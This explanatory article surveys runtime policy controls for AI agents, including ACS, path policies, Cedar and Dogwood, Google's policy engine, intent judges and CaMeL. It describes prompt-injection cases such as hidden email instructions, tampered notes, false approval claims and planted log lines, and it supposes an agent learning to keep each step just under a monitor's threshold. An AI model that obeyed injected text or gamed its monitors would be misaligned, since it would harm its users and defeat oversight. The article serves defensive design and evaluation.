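Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library that supplies the agent's loop and its connections to tools. Most frameworks let developers insert checks, but each does so in its own way. A company that uses three frameworks has to write the same email rule three times, and its security team has no single place to read or change it. General policy engines such as Open Policy Agent solve part of the problem, but they aren't designed around an agent's loop, so a developer must still decide when to call the engine, what to send it and what to do with the result.

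Microsoft presents ACS as a way to standardise those decisions. In the announcement, a Python program and a Node.js program load the same manifest and email rule, submit the same tool call and receive the same denial. A team can keep its rules when it moves its agent to a different framework. Other companies can use the format too. For example, Geordie, which sells software for controlling agents, lets customers import and export policies in ACS format.

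Somebody still has to write and maintain the code that connects the toolkit to each framework. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*, the toolkit attaches to each framework's own extension points, such as the callbacks in LangChain and the plugins in Google's Agent Development Kit. The connecting code also has to produce snapshots in a consistent form. The email rule looks for a tool called `send_email` with a recipient field called `to`. If another team's agent uses `mail_client` and `recipients` instead, the conditions on the tool's name and the recipient's address will both fail, and the default will allow the email. A company that wants portable rules therefore also has to standardize the names of its tools and their arguments.

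ACS already has two versions. Microsoft copied the original specification into the toolkit and then changed it, and the guide to the engine lists "divergences from upstream ACS". One of them is the `transform` verdict, which replaced the original method of redacting text. A rule that uses the original method would have to be rewritten to run in the toolkit.

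## Policies on Paths: rules about sequences of actions

Posting to a chat channel shared with another company may be harmless until the agent reads a confidential document. After that, a post may leak what the agent read, even though the read and the post are each allowed on their own. Microsoft's ACS can catch the leak if the host includes the earlier read in its snapshot, but someone still has to work out what form a rule about a sequence should take.

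Kaptein and colleagues proposed a general form for rules about sequences of actions in March 2026. They define an agent's path as the sequence of steps it takes, and a policy as a function that scores the next step given the path so far.

### A policy as a function

A path is a list of steps, P = (s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub>, …, s<sub>n</sub>). Each step s<sub>i</sub> = (τ<sub>i</sub>, d<sub>in,i</sub>, d<sub>out,i</sub>) records a type, an input and an output. The type may be a call to a language model, a call to a tool or a delegation to another agent. Before the agent takes its next step, each policy j computes

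π<sub>j</sub>(A, P<sub>i</sub>, s<sup>∗</sup>, Σ) → [0, 1].

| Input | Meaning | In the chat example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent, with its registered purpose, owner and tools | A research assistant that belongs to the finance team |
| P<sub>i</sub> | The steps taken so far | It has read meeting notes and a confidential forecast |
| s<sup>∗</sup> | The type and input of the proposed step, which has no output yet | A post to the shared channel, with its text |
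| Σ | Facts the organisation keeps about all its agents | The most sensitive data each agent has read |

The output is the probability that the proposed step would violate policy j. Most practical rules return only 0 or 1. For example, an approval rule returns 1 if a high-risk agent proposes an external action and its path contains no human approval.

The organisation's state, Σ, makes it possible to detect violations that no single path reveals. For example, a bank may have to keep its traders from learning what its advisers know about pending deals. If an advisory agent reads deal data and then delegates a task to a trading agent, each agent has stayed within its own permissions. Only software with access to both paths can detect that deal information may have reached the trading agent.

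Kaptein and colleagues require every policy to be deterministic, so that an auditor can reproduce a decision from the record. A company can still use a language model's judgement, but the call to that model becomes a step in the path. The software that evaluates the policies can keep a short running record of facts such as the highest sensitivity so far, whether anyone has given approval, and the number of steps, so it doesn't have to reread the whole path each time.

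### Fixed permissions and prompts in the same terms

Ordinary access control fits this form as a special case:

π<sub>access</sub>(A, P<sub>i</sub>, s<sup>∗</sup>, Σ) = 0 if τ<sup>∗</sup> ∈ Allowed(A), and 1 otherwise.

The function uses only the agent and the type of action, τ<sup>∗</sup>. It ignores the path, so it returns the same result for the chat post before and after the agent reads the forecast. Attribute-based systems can use more of the inputs. If a company included an agent's history as an attribute, it would in effect be writing a path policy.

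In their abstract, Kaptein and colleagues call prompting a special case too, but in the formal argument they conclude that it is "not a case at all". A prompt doesn't return a score for any particular step, so software has nothing to enforce.

### From scores to a decision

Several policies may apply to one step. The framework combines their outputs into a single score,

v<sub>i</sub> = 1 − ∏<sub>j</sub> (1 − π<sub>j</sub>(A, P<sub>i</sub>, s<sup>∗</sup>, Σ)).

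Each factor is the probability that the step complies with one policy. The product of these factors is the probability that it complies with all of them, and 1 minus that product is the probability that it violates at least one.

The chat example uses two of the paper's policies, with invented numbers. The first applies to steps that send data outside the organisation. It returns σ<sub>max</sub>/σ<sub>ceiling</sub>, the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has read divided by the top of the scale, here 10. The second discourages runaway tasks with a score that rises steadily with each step and reaches 1 at a maximum number of steps, here 50.

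| | First post | Second post |
|---|---|---|
| Data read so far | Meeting notes (sensitivity 1) | Meeting notes (1) and the forecast (8) |
| Data policy | 1/10 = 0.1 | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| Length policy | 5 of 50 steps = 0.1 | 10 of 50 steps = 0.2 |
| Combined score | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 | 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.84 |

A decision function, δ, turns the score into one of three outcomes: the system lets the action pass, blocks it and ends the task, or "steers" by pausing to ask a person for approval or to give the agent a hint. If the company passes scores below 0.3 and blocks scores of 0.8 or more, the first post goes out and the second does not.

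The company chooses its thresholds to get as much useful work done as possible within a risk budget, B. The budget limits the expected number of tasks that finish in violation, which the framework estimates by adding up the scores at each task's last step. The data policy returns 0 for any step that sends nothing outside, so if a risky post passed and the agent then finished with a harmless step, the post would not count against the budget. A company could fix this by carrying the highest score forward.

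The framework's scores are also not yet calibrated as probabilities, because nobody has enough labelled records to do it. Kyvvu, the authors' company, has built an engine on the framework and treats the scores as indications of severity instead. A score of 0.84 therefore means little more than "worse than 0.19". Ten policies that each return 0.1 combine to 0.65, so a large set of policies may block an action that none of them would block alone. Besanson credits the framework with a precise account of how likely a violation is, but would add a queue for human review that considers how long each action stays reversible.

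The formula for the combined score also assumes that violations are independent. In the example, the true probability could be as low as 0.8 if the less likely violation occurred only together with the other, or as high as 1 if the two never occurred together. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows how this assumption can change a decision. Its example agent takes a file that is 90% likely to contain sensitive data and redacts it with a tool that fails 10% of the time. The agent then merges the result with a file that is 20% likely to be sensitive and emails everything to an outside company. Assuming independence, the probability of a leak is 27.2%. In the worst case it is 30%, because the tool may fail on exactly the files that are sensitive. A company that blocks actions when the probability of a leak reaches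 30% would therefore allow the email if it assumed independence and block it if it used the worst case.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead calculate a bound on the worst case. The calculation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average in two sets of agent tasks. But over a long path, the bound can rise to 100% even when each separate risk is small. They still support combining scores before applying a threshold. In another of their examples, two messages have a 45% and a 25% chance of being confidential. Each is below a 50% threshold, but the chance that at least one is confidential is 59% under the product formula.

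### Checking before the action or afterwards

The framework can run in two modes. In the first, software intercepts each step and evaluates the policies before the step happens, so it can prevent violations. In the second, the software evaluates the policies afterwards from logs, so it can only report violations. A company that uses another firm's agent service may be limited to the second mode, because some services provide logs but no way to intercept actions. Kaptein and colleagues also recommend running a new policy in a log-only mode first, to see which legitimate work it would have stopped.

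In either mode, a path policy depends on what the system has recorded. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs against five general rules, such as one that forbids irreversible actions without prior approval. The rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks. They also flagged 29.3% of 123 harmless runs overall and 79.2% of the harmless banking runs. The AgentDojo logs contain no approvals, so a rule requiring approval flagged every action of a risky type.

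An attacker may also be able to write into the history. Kekatos and colleagues tested rules that check where a value, such as a payee's account, came from. Planting a single line in the recorded data defeated a simple version of this check in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Accepting the value only from the lookup that should have produced it prevented this, without losing detections or adding false alarms.

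Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that checking before execution has a further limit, because an agent that can run code may act outside the intercepting layer. Complete interception is therefore an assumption about the agent's environment. A script may also appear in the path as a single step, so the policies cannot check what happens inside it. For high-risk uses, Kaptein and colleagues advise restricting code execution or confining it to an environment the organisation governs. They also assume that agents do not plan around the checks. They considered this reasonable for the agents of early 2026 but fragile, because an agent with long-term memory and access to its own scores could learn to keep each step just under the threshold.

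### State machines and duties

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a governance framework from the model-risk team at Barclays, uses finite-state machines, one of its six parts, to express rules about sequences. A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed set of states, and events move it between them. In the rule for bank transfers, the machine starts idle and moves to "pending approval" when an agent calls the transfer tool. If a manager approves within 60 seconds, the machine accepts the transfer; otherwise, it can report a violation. The bank has to hold the transfer during that minute, or the report may come after the money has gone. For the chat example, a machine could change state when the agent reads the forecast and treat any later post to the shared channel as a violation.

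People can draw such a machine and check it by hand, which is partly why MI9 usually keeps each pattern under ten events. The engine will miss some violations when events arrive late. Wang and colleagues accept this because they consider it worse to stop legitimate work by mistake.

In the reported tests, MI9 detected 99.81% of violations across 1,033 synthetic scenarios. Two combinations of existing monitoring tools with a policy engine detected 93.98% and 68.52%. But MI9 blocked only 57.8% of attempted violations. These figures are weak evidence of how MI9 would perform in a real bank, because language models wrote the scenarios, generated the governance logs and scored the results. The reported false positive rate is the share of alarms that were false, so it does not measure how often MI9 would interrupt harmless work.

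*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) takes its rules from deontic logic, the logic of permission and duty. Its prototype, AgenticRei, has four kinds of rule, which the paper illustrates with an agent that makes payments.

| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Prohibition | The agent may not make a high-value payment on its own |
| Permission | It may make the payment if it presents approval from the treasury |
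| Obligation | It must then file a report with FinCEN, the US financial-crime agency, within 15 days |
| Dispensation | It need not file the report if the other party is legally exempt |

A separate priority rule makes the permission override the prohibition, so the outcome does not depend on the order in which the software reads the rules. The obligation goes beyond the function that Kaptein and colleagues define, which only scores the next step. AgenticRei can only partly enforce this obligation. It always registers the obligation when it allows the payment, but it cannot make the agent file the report and can only track the deadline and raise an alert.

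MI9 and AgenticRei differ less than Joshi and colleagues suggest when they write that MI9 cannot express obligations. An MI9 rule can require one event to follow another within a set time, and MI9 has priority rules for overlapping patterns, but it has no way to waive a duty. AgenticRei's store of rules does not include the history of a session, so it could catch the chat leak only if other software supplied the fact that the agent had read the forecast.

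AgenticRei took under 10 milliseconds per decision on a single machine, mostly for communication between programs. Joshi and colleagues simulated the credential checks and did not test how many violations the prototype catches.

### What policy languages still lack

Tallam's five-plane architecture handles the chat example by changing the agent's permissions partway through the session. A "reasoning plane" sets what an agent may do, and the other four planes (network, identity, endpoint and data) enforce those permissions. When the agent reads a confidential document, the reasoning plane removes the agent's permission to send anything outside for the rest of the session. The later post then fails, as would a harmless message to the same channel.

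Tallam admits that the requirements for writing such policies "are not met by current policy languages without extension". A suitable language would have to express:

- conditions on every person and agent in a chain of delegation
- the removal of a permission for the rest of a session
- outcomes between allowing and denying, such as changing the arguments or waiting for a condition
- conditions on what happened earlier in the session
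- separate instructions for each of the four enforcing planes

Cedar and Rego each cover part of this list. Tallam suggests wrapping an existing language in software that handles the rest, rather than creating a new one. ACS, which Microsoft published in the same month, takes roughly this approach with its snapshots and additional verdicts.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a policy language whose rules can depend on earlier events, though it can still only allow or deny an action. A Sapien policy describes the permitted sequences of tool calls, and software compiles it into a state machine. For example, if a user asks an agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the agent must first list the transactions. It may then send money only to a sender on that list, and only in the matching amount. A language model writes a new policy for each task from the user's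 request and the tools' documentation, before the agent reads any outside text.

Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They compared Sapien with a list of allowed tools written for each task.

| Benchmark | Attacks ruled out by the tool list | Attacks ruled out by Sapien |
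|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: 949 attacks on short tasks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon: 212 attacks on long tasks, one model | 32.4% | 64.6% |

The advantage is larger on Toolathlon because its attacks misuse tools that the task needs, as in the chat example. On AgentDojo, agents using Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy. The exact checks took less than a millisecond each, but writing the policy took 148 seconds per task on Toolathlon. Tasks there took an average of 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without a policy.

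The researchers also disabled a tool for running Python on Toolathlon, because rules about a call's arguments cannot control what an arbitrary program does. Of the Toolathlon attacks that Sapien still permitted, 84% depended on the meaning of content, for example false information in a file that the agent was allowed to write. Sapien can send a language model narrow yes-or-no questions about such content, but the researchers assumed in their test that an attacker could fool that model too.

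## Amazon and Google: rules written in English

The people who write a company's refund policy rarely know how to write Rego or design a state machine. Amazon and Google each offer a service that lets an administrator write a rule in English and applies it to an agent's tool calls. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, translates the rule into a formal language before it takes effect. Google instead has a language model read the English rule each time the agent proposes an action.

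In the guide to its service, Google Cloud gives the example rule "Disallow automated processing of refund requests, for amounts in excess of $75" and tests it on a customer who wants a refund for an $89 order. Amazon's and Google's services should both block that refund, but they can fail in different ways.

### Amazon's translation into Cedar

AWS made its service generally available in March 2026, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The agent reaches its tools through the AgentCore Gateway. A policy engine attached to the gateway holds the rules and decides whether to allow each call, and the gateway enforces the decision. The gateway also hides from the model any tool that the rules would always deny. The service covers only calls that pass through the gateway, so it would have missed the PocketOS agent's direct request to Railway.

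The rules are in Cedar, a language that AWS designed for authorisation. An administrator can write Cedar directly or describe the rule in English and have a language model translate it. Google's $75 rule would need rewriting before translation, because AWS asks in *Writing policies in natural language* for rules that state who may act, with which tool and under what conditions. AWS marks "Allow processing refunds under $500" as incomplete because it names no agent, and rejects "when the amount is reasonable" as too vague. A suitable version of Google's rule would be "Allow refund-agent to process refunds when the amount is $75 or less."

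AWS's documentation has a refund rule with a $500 limit. Adapted to the $75 limit, with the names shortened and the conditions in a different order, it looks like this:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
) when {
  context.input.amount <= 75 &&
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent"
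};
```

The principal is the caller, the action is the tool and the resource is the gateway. The caller's username comes from its login token, which the model cannot change, but the amount comes from the tool call the model wrote. When the agent tries to refund $89, the condition on the amount fails and the rule does not apply. Cedar denies anything that no rule permits, so the gateway blocks the refund.

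Cedar has two kinds of rule, `permit` and `forbid`. A call goes ahead only if at least one `permit` matches it and no `forbid` does. The order of the rules makes no difference. Cedar already denies calls by default, but a `forbid` also protects against later mistakes. Suppose a colleague adds a rule that permits every support agent to refund up to $200. The $89 refund would now match that broader rule, but a separate rule that forbids refunds above $75 would still block it.

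The translation drops the word "automated". The Cedar rule treats every refund that reaches the gateway as automated, including one a supervisor has approved. Allowing approved refunds requires a rule that can account for earlier events, which Cedar does not support on its own.

### Automated checks on the translation

In AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, Hadarean and Tristan describe two stages of checks on a translated rule. The first compares the rule with a schema, a list of the available tools and their arguments that AWS generates from the tools' descriptions. This catches a rule that refers to `issue_refund` when the tool's real name is `process_refund`. It also catches wrong data types. For example, a tool may declare an amount as a whole number or a decimal, and Cedar compares the two differently.

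The second stage, Cedar Analysis, converts the rule into a mathematical formula and checks it for logical errors. In one of AWS's examples, a refund rule requires the customer's tier to be both "Gold" and "Platinum". No customer can be both, so the rule permits nothing; its author presumably meant "or". Another rule permits a discount on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which covers every order. When either stage finds an error, the system uses it to guide a correction.

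AWS also analyses a new rule together with the existing ones. For example, one rule might permit refunds under $100 for gold customers while another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each is reasonable on its own, but together they block every refund the first was meant to allow. By default, AWS refuses to create a rule if the analysis finds a problem, but an administrator can choose to ignore the findings.

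Another tool compares two versions of a set of rules. In AWS's example, an exception originally excluded all limited-edition products from a bulk discount. An edit then added a condition limiting the exception to orders above 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the added condition looks stricter, because it narrows the exception. The tool labels the new version "more permissive". It would give the same label to a change that raised the refund limit from $75 to $750.

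None of these checks establishes that the first version of a rule has the right limit. If the model wrote 750 instead of 75, the rule would still pass, because it would refer to a real tool, use the right type of number and permit some refunds but not others. The unit could also be wrong. If the administrator gave the limit as 7,500 cents but the tool counted in dollars, a rule that kept the number 7,500 would allow refunds of up to $7,500. In AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, Swamy, Bai and Dong acknowledge that validation does not confirm that a rule matches its author's meaning. AWS therefore returns each rule beside the English sentence it came from, so that a person can compare them.

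### How accurate the translation is

AWS reports that its feedback loop "significantly improves the accuracy of the generated policies" but gives no figure. To measure accuracy, researchers need a correct policy to compare with each translation. *AutoCedar* (2026) points out that existing collections of English requirements do not include correct Cedar policies. The paper describes a similar system, which also sends a verifier's findings back to the model that writes the Cedar.

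The researchers therefore built 200 test cases in reverse, starting with formal specifications, compiling them into Cedar, and then having a language model rewrite them as an organisation's requirements in English. The test may be easier than real use because every requirement in it has a correct Cedar translation, while some sentences in a staff handbook do not.

Translating a written policy into software rules can leave parts of it out. *NOMOS* (2026) compiled the customer-service policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop into checks on tool calls. The compiler found candidate rules in only six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the shop policy's twelve. Software cannot enforce a clause that never became a rule, and tests based on the compiled rules will not reveal the omission.

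For the clauses it did cover, automatic compilation compared well with writing rules by hand. On 50 airline tasks, the success rate on a single attempt was 47.6% with rules compiled by a small local model, 46.4% with rules compiled by a leading commercial model and 42.8% with hand-written rules. The sample is too small to rank the three reliably. Compiling with the commercial model cost $1.02, so a company's main expense would probably be staff time spent reviewing the rules.

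*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that automates part of that review. It checks the Cedar policy against a schema and uses a second language model to judge whether the policy matches the meaning of the original instructions. The second model may be wrong, but it runs before deployment, when a person can still correct the policy.

### Approvals and split refunds

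A Cedar rule applies to one call at a time. If an agent refunds the $89 order in two parts, $50 and $39, each part is below the limit and the gateway allows both. In the week of 28 July 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier events in a session. A Dogwood rule could apply the refund limit to the total already requested for an order.

Dogwood can also restore the meaning of "automated" by treating refunds that a supervisor has approved differently. In an AWS example, a rule forbids refunds above $500 unless a supervisor has approved that charge in the past 30 minutes. If the limit were $75, the agent could refund the $89 order after obtaining approval. The rule compares the charge number in the approval with the one in the refund, so approval for one order cannot authorise a refund on another. The company would also need a `permit` that covers refunds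 above $75, because the rule only removes permissions.

Small differences in wording can change what such rules allow. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a $5,000 limit on total transfers and an agent that sends three transfers of $2,000 at once. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, whereas a rule that adds up requested transfers blocks the third. The same could happen with the two parts of the $89 refund.

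Cedar's automated analysis does not work on the extension's conditions about earlier events, so a set of rules that uses them cannot be automatically checked for contradictions and overlaps. The history also covers only one session. A customer who received $50 in one conversation could ask for the other $39 in a new one, and the rule would not take the earlier $50 into account.

AWS's translation into Dogwood begins by splitting a document into single rules and setting aside those that it cannot express. Swamy, Bai and Dong give four reasons for setting a rule aside:

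- It does not concern a particular action, such as "exercise sound professional judgment".
- It asks for a change to the content, such as removing a Social Security number, when the engine can only permit or deny.
- It needs something the language lacks, such as a calendar of bank holidays.
- It needs information from outside the session, such as a customer's transfers across several conversations.

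The system returns these sentences to the administrator in a separate list. This is safer than forcing a translation, because a rule with the wrong meaning could pass validation and appear to work.

### Google's reading at run time

Google's semantic governance policies also depend on a gateway, but this one intercepts messages between the agent and its model as well as between the agent and its tools. Suppose the customer asks for a refund on the $89 order and the model proposes a call to `process_refund`. The gateway holds the model's response before it reaches the agent. Each request from the agent carries an identity token, which the gateway uses to find that agent's rules. The gateway then sends the proposed call, the rules and the chat history to Google's policy engine, where a language model evaluates the call.

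The engine considers five inputs.

| Input | In the refund example |
|---|---|
| The user's current prompt | The customer's request for a refund |
| Constraints | The $75 rule, in English |
| The tools manifest | The agent's tools and any rules attached to a particular tool |
| Chat history | Earlier messages, which may mention the price |
| Suggested tool calls | `process_refund` with an amount of $89 |

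It makes two checks, and the call must pass both. The first compares the call with what the user asked for. The customer asked for a refund, so the $89 call passes. The second compares the call with the company's constraints, and the call fails because $89 is more than $75. The engine removes the call from the model's response and replaces it with a denial and a reason. The agent can then tell the customer why it did not issue the refund.

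The intent check covers actions that break no company rule but don't fit the user's request. If a user asks for a summary of their calendar and the model proposes sending an email, the engine should deny the email even if the agent is allowed to send one. This works best when the request is specific. In another of Google's examples, a user named Jordan tells an agent to read new emails and "process what you can". One email contains a hidden instruction to forward every message to an outside address. The engine would have to decide whether forwarding counts as processing, which is hard because Jordan's request is vague. An administrator can switch off the intent check and keep only the company's constraints.

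Google says enabling the engine takes two to three minutes, or up to 20 when demand is high, not counting the networking work described in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*. An agent also needs a particular kind of identity and a gateway setting when the company deploys it. Neither can be added later, so a company has to redeploy any agent that lacks them. For testing, Google offers a dry-run mode that records verdicts without blocking anything, and AWS has a similar log-only mode.

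Google's guides do not give error rates or typical delays, but they include a sample log entry for a check that permitted a refund. The check used 1,859 tokens, 1,816 of them to read the inputs. Checks in a long conversation would use more because the engine also reads the chat history. The engine records the tokens used by every check, so a company can measure the usage for its own agents. The agent has to receive each model response in one piece, because the engine cannot evaluate a response that arrives word by word.

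Google's sample configuration is fail-closed, but the engine checks responses only from model services whose web paths are listed there. If a developer moves the agent to a model on an unlisted path, the gateway will not consult the engine, and Google's troubleshooting table describes the result as "No verdict at all". The refund would presumably go ahead unchecked.

### The same rule on harder cases

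The $89 order is an easy case for both services if the refund tool has an `amount` argument. The other versions in the table show what each approach requires. Neither company has published results for these cases, so the table gives the behaviour expected from how each service works.

| Case | Cedar rule with a $75 limit | Google's model |
|---|---|---|
| The call contains an amount of $89 | Denies it every time | Should deny it |
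| The refund tool accepts only an order number | Has no amount to compare | Can deny it if the price appears in the conversation |
| The agent refunds $50 and then $39 | Allows both | May notice the first refund in the chat history |
| The agent refunds $40 on the wrong order | Allows it | Should notice the mismatch with the request |
| The customer falsely claims that a manager has approved the $89 refund | Ignores the claim | May believe it |

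The order-number case shows the main limitation of compiled rules. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a rule can use only the tool's declared arguments as context, though some of AWS's other examples also use the current time. If the refund tool looks up the price itself, the rule cannot refer to it. A developer would have to add an amount to the tool's arguments and make sure the tool refunds exactly that amount. Otherwise the agent could enter $60 and trigger a refund of $89.

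Google's model can use the conversation to apply rules such as "allow shipping requests only for addresses that have been previously validated", without needing a separate field for each fact. But a customer or attacker can also write in that conversation. A false claim of approval doesn't affect the Cedar rule because the rule doesn't use the customer's message.

A translation error happens once, before deployment, and then affects every matching call until someone fixes it. A reviewer can find it by reading the rule or testing an $89 refund. A model that reads the rule at run time can make a new error on any call, so a successful test shows less about the next call. The error rates of the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

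### How well a model judges intent

Google has not published accuracy figures, but Ge (2026) tested a similar check on intent in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*. Ge's Layered Governance Architecture has four layers: a sandbox, an independent model that judges each tool call, limited permissions for communication between agents, and an audit log that nobody can alter.

The judge receives a task and a proposed tool call and returns ALLOW or BLOCK with a one-sentence reason. It receives no company rules, so it would allow the $89 refund if the task was to refund the order. The results therefore apply only to the first of Google's two checks.

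The benchmark contains 1,081 tool calls, 504 harmless and 577 malicious. In one case, the task is to summarise meeting notes, but the proposed call downloads and runs a program from an attacker's website. The main results come from 464 harmless calls and 457 malicious ones caused by hidden instructions or false entries in a knowledge base. The table shows the English results.

| Judge | False negative rate | False positive rate | Median delay |
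|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5.7% | 29.2% | 0.5 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% | 37.7% | 0.7 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.0% | 23.7% | 2.2 s |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.5% | 20.1% | 1.2 s |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.6% | 12.3% | 1.1 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then GPT-4o-mini | 7.4% | 6.7% | 3.0 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then Qwen2.5-14B | 5.3% | 9.7% | 3.0 s |

All five models caught most of the attacks but also blocked many harmless calls. In the last two rows, a second model reviews only the calls that the first rejects, and the system blocks a call only if both models reject it. This reduces false alarms, but it adds delay and lets through some attacks that the first model caught.

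False alarms are a bigger problem in practice than on the benchmark, where about half of the calls are attacks. Ge also considers a system in which only 1% of calls are attacks. Out of 10,000 calls, GPT-4o-mini would block about 95 of the 100 attacks and about 1,220 of the 9,900 harmless calls, so only 7% of its blocks would be correct. With the 3.2% false positive rate it had on the Chinese version of the benchmark, 23% would be correct. Ge concludes that an intent judge should not be the only safeguard and that a person or an automatic rollback should deal with the calls it blocks.

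A determined attacker would probably get past the judges more often than the false negative rates suggest. GPT-4o-mini generated the benchmark, and Ge checked the labels on a 10% sample. When Ge wrote 30 new examples designed to deceive a judge, GPT-4o-mini caught only 50% of them and the two larger Qwen models caught 63%. The judges did worst on examples that invoked a false authority, catching only 30–50% of them. The sample is small, but it suggests that a customer could realistically attack a refund agent by falsely claiming to have a manager's approval.

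The judges also did worse on malicious plugins, which perform the requested task while secretly doing something else, such as copying a document to an outside server. The judges that did not simply block most plugins detected 75% to 94% of the malicious ones. Part of each such call matches the task, so comparing it with the user's request is less likely to reveal the problem.

All five judges are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and a current model may well do better. The delay depends partly on how the company runs the model. Ge cut the median delay for Qwen3.5-9B on the Chinese data from 1,981 to 303 milliseconds by limiting its answers to 10 tokens instead of 50, with almost no loss in detection. However, 10 tokens leave little room for a reason, which Google's engine provides so that the agent can explain a refusal. In a test of all four layers on 100 calls, the median delay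 was 980 milliseconds, and everything except the judge contributed only about 18 milliseconds.

### Exact rules first, then a model

A company can combine the two approaches by applying exact rules first and then consulting a model. *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, a position paper by Haryanto, proposes such a design, but Haryanto has not built or tested it.

In Haryanto's design, an accountable person writes a mandate that the agent cannot change. The mandate has an expiry date and names someone to handle cases outside its scope. It also has three main parts, shown here for the refund agent.

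| Part of the mandate | Refund example |
|---|---|
| The purpose, in ordinary language | Resolve complaints fairly without paying out more than the company owes |
| Exact constraints that software can evaluate | The amount is at most $75 |
| Guidance for cases near the boundary | Refer the case to a supervisor if the agent seems to be splitting a refund |

When the agent proposes an action, software first checks it against the exact constraints. The software can allow the action, deny it or refer it to the named person. It would refer the $89 refund to a supervisor at this stage, which fits a rule against automated refunds. If the agent proposed a $50 refund as the first of two parts, the action would pass this stage, and a language model would then compare it with the purpose and the guidance. The model might detect that the order cost $89 and refer the case to the supervisor.

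The model can only make the outcome stricter, by turning an approval into a denial or a referral. It cannot overrule the exact constraints, so a customer who convinces it that a manager has approved the refund still cannot get more than $75 without the supervisor. In Ge's two-model arrangement, by contrast, the second model can only release calls that the first has blocked. This reduces false positives, whereas Haryanto's arrangement reduces false negatives.

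Haryanto's design would therefore produce more false alarms than exact rules alone. The paper describes the second stage as a check on boundary cases, but its algorithm sends every action that passes the first stage to the model. If the model had GPT-4o-mini's 12.3% false positive rate, about one in eight legitimate refunds below $75 would go to a supervisor or fail. The model's check would also delay every legitimate refund below $75 by about a second.

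A company could avoid much of this by using an exact rule to select the cases that need judgement, such as a second refund on the same order or an amount just below the limit. Ge similarly suggests that low-risk actions, such as reading a file, could skip the judge.

Dogwood already allows some such combinations. A rule can call one of AWS's content classifiers and forbid an action if the score is too high. In AWS's example, the gateway rejects a bank customer's dispute if the classifier's score for the presence of a Social Security number is at least 0.2. Because a `forbid` overrides every `permit`, a classifier used this way can block an action that the exact rules allow but cannot approve one that they forbid. Google similarly tells customers to keep using ordinary access controls and rate limits alongside its model.

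## CaMeL and Chrome: keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides

Google's policy engine may accept a customer's false claim that a manager gave approval, because the model inside it reads the customer's messages. The model that plans the agent's actions also reads them. Some designers assume that any model exposed to hostile text may follow instructions in it, so they keep such text away from a model that makes important decisions. CaMeL, a research system from Google DeepMind, keeps it away from the planning model, while Google's Chrome browser keeps it away from a checking model.

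### The dual LLM pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Simon Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two large language models (LLMs). The privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and calls tools. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and anything else an attacker could have written, and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes work between them.

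Suppose a user requests a summary of their latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`. When the privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`, the controller sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`. The privileged model receives only a notice that the summary is ready, then requests that the controller show `$VAR2` to the user. Because the privileged model receives variable names instead of the email's text, an instruction in the email to delete the inbox never reaches a model that could delete anything.

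Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model sorts an email into one of a fixed set of categories and the controller can check that the answer is on the list before passing it on. He still called the solution "pretty bad", mainly because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake could also let hostile text through to the privileged model.

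In March 2025, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described another gap in the pattern in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address. The privileged model can plan every step correctly, but the quarantined model has to find the address in the notes. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the assistant will send the document there.

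### CaMeL's plan, interpreter and labels

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", to close this gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. With the names and wording changed, the program looks like this:

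```
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Which address is Bob's?", email, EmailAddress)
send_email(address, "Tomorrow", "A reminder that we meet tomorrow.")
```

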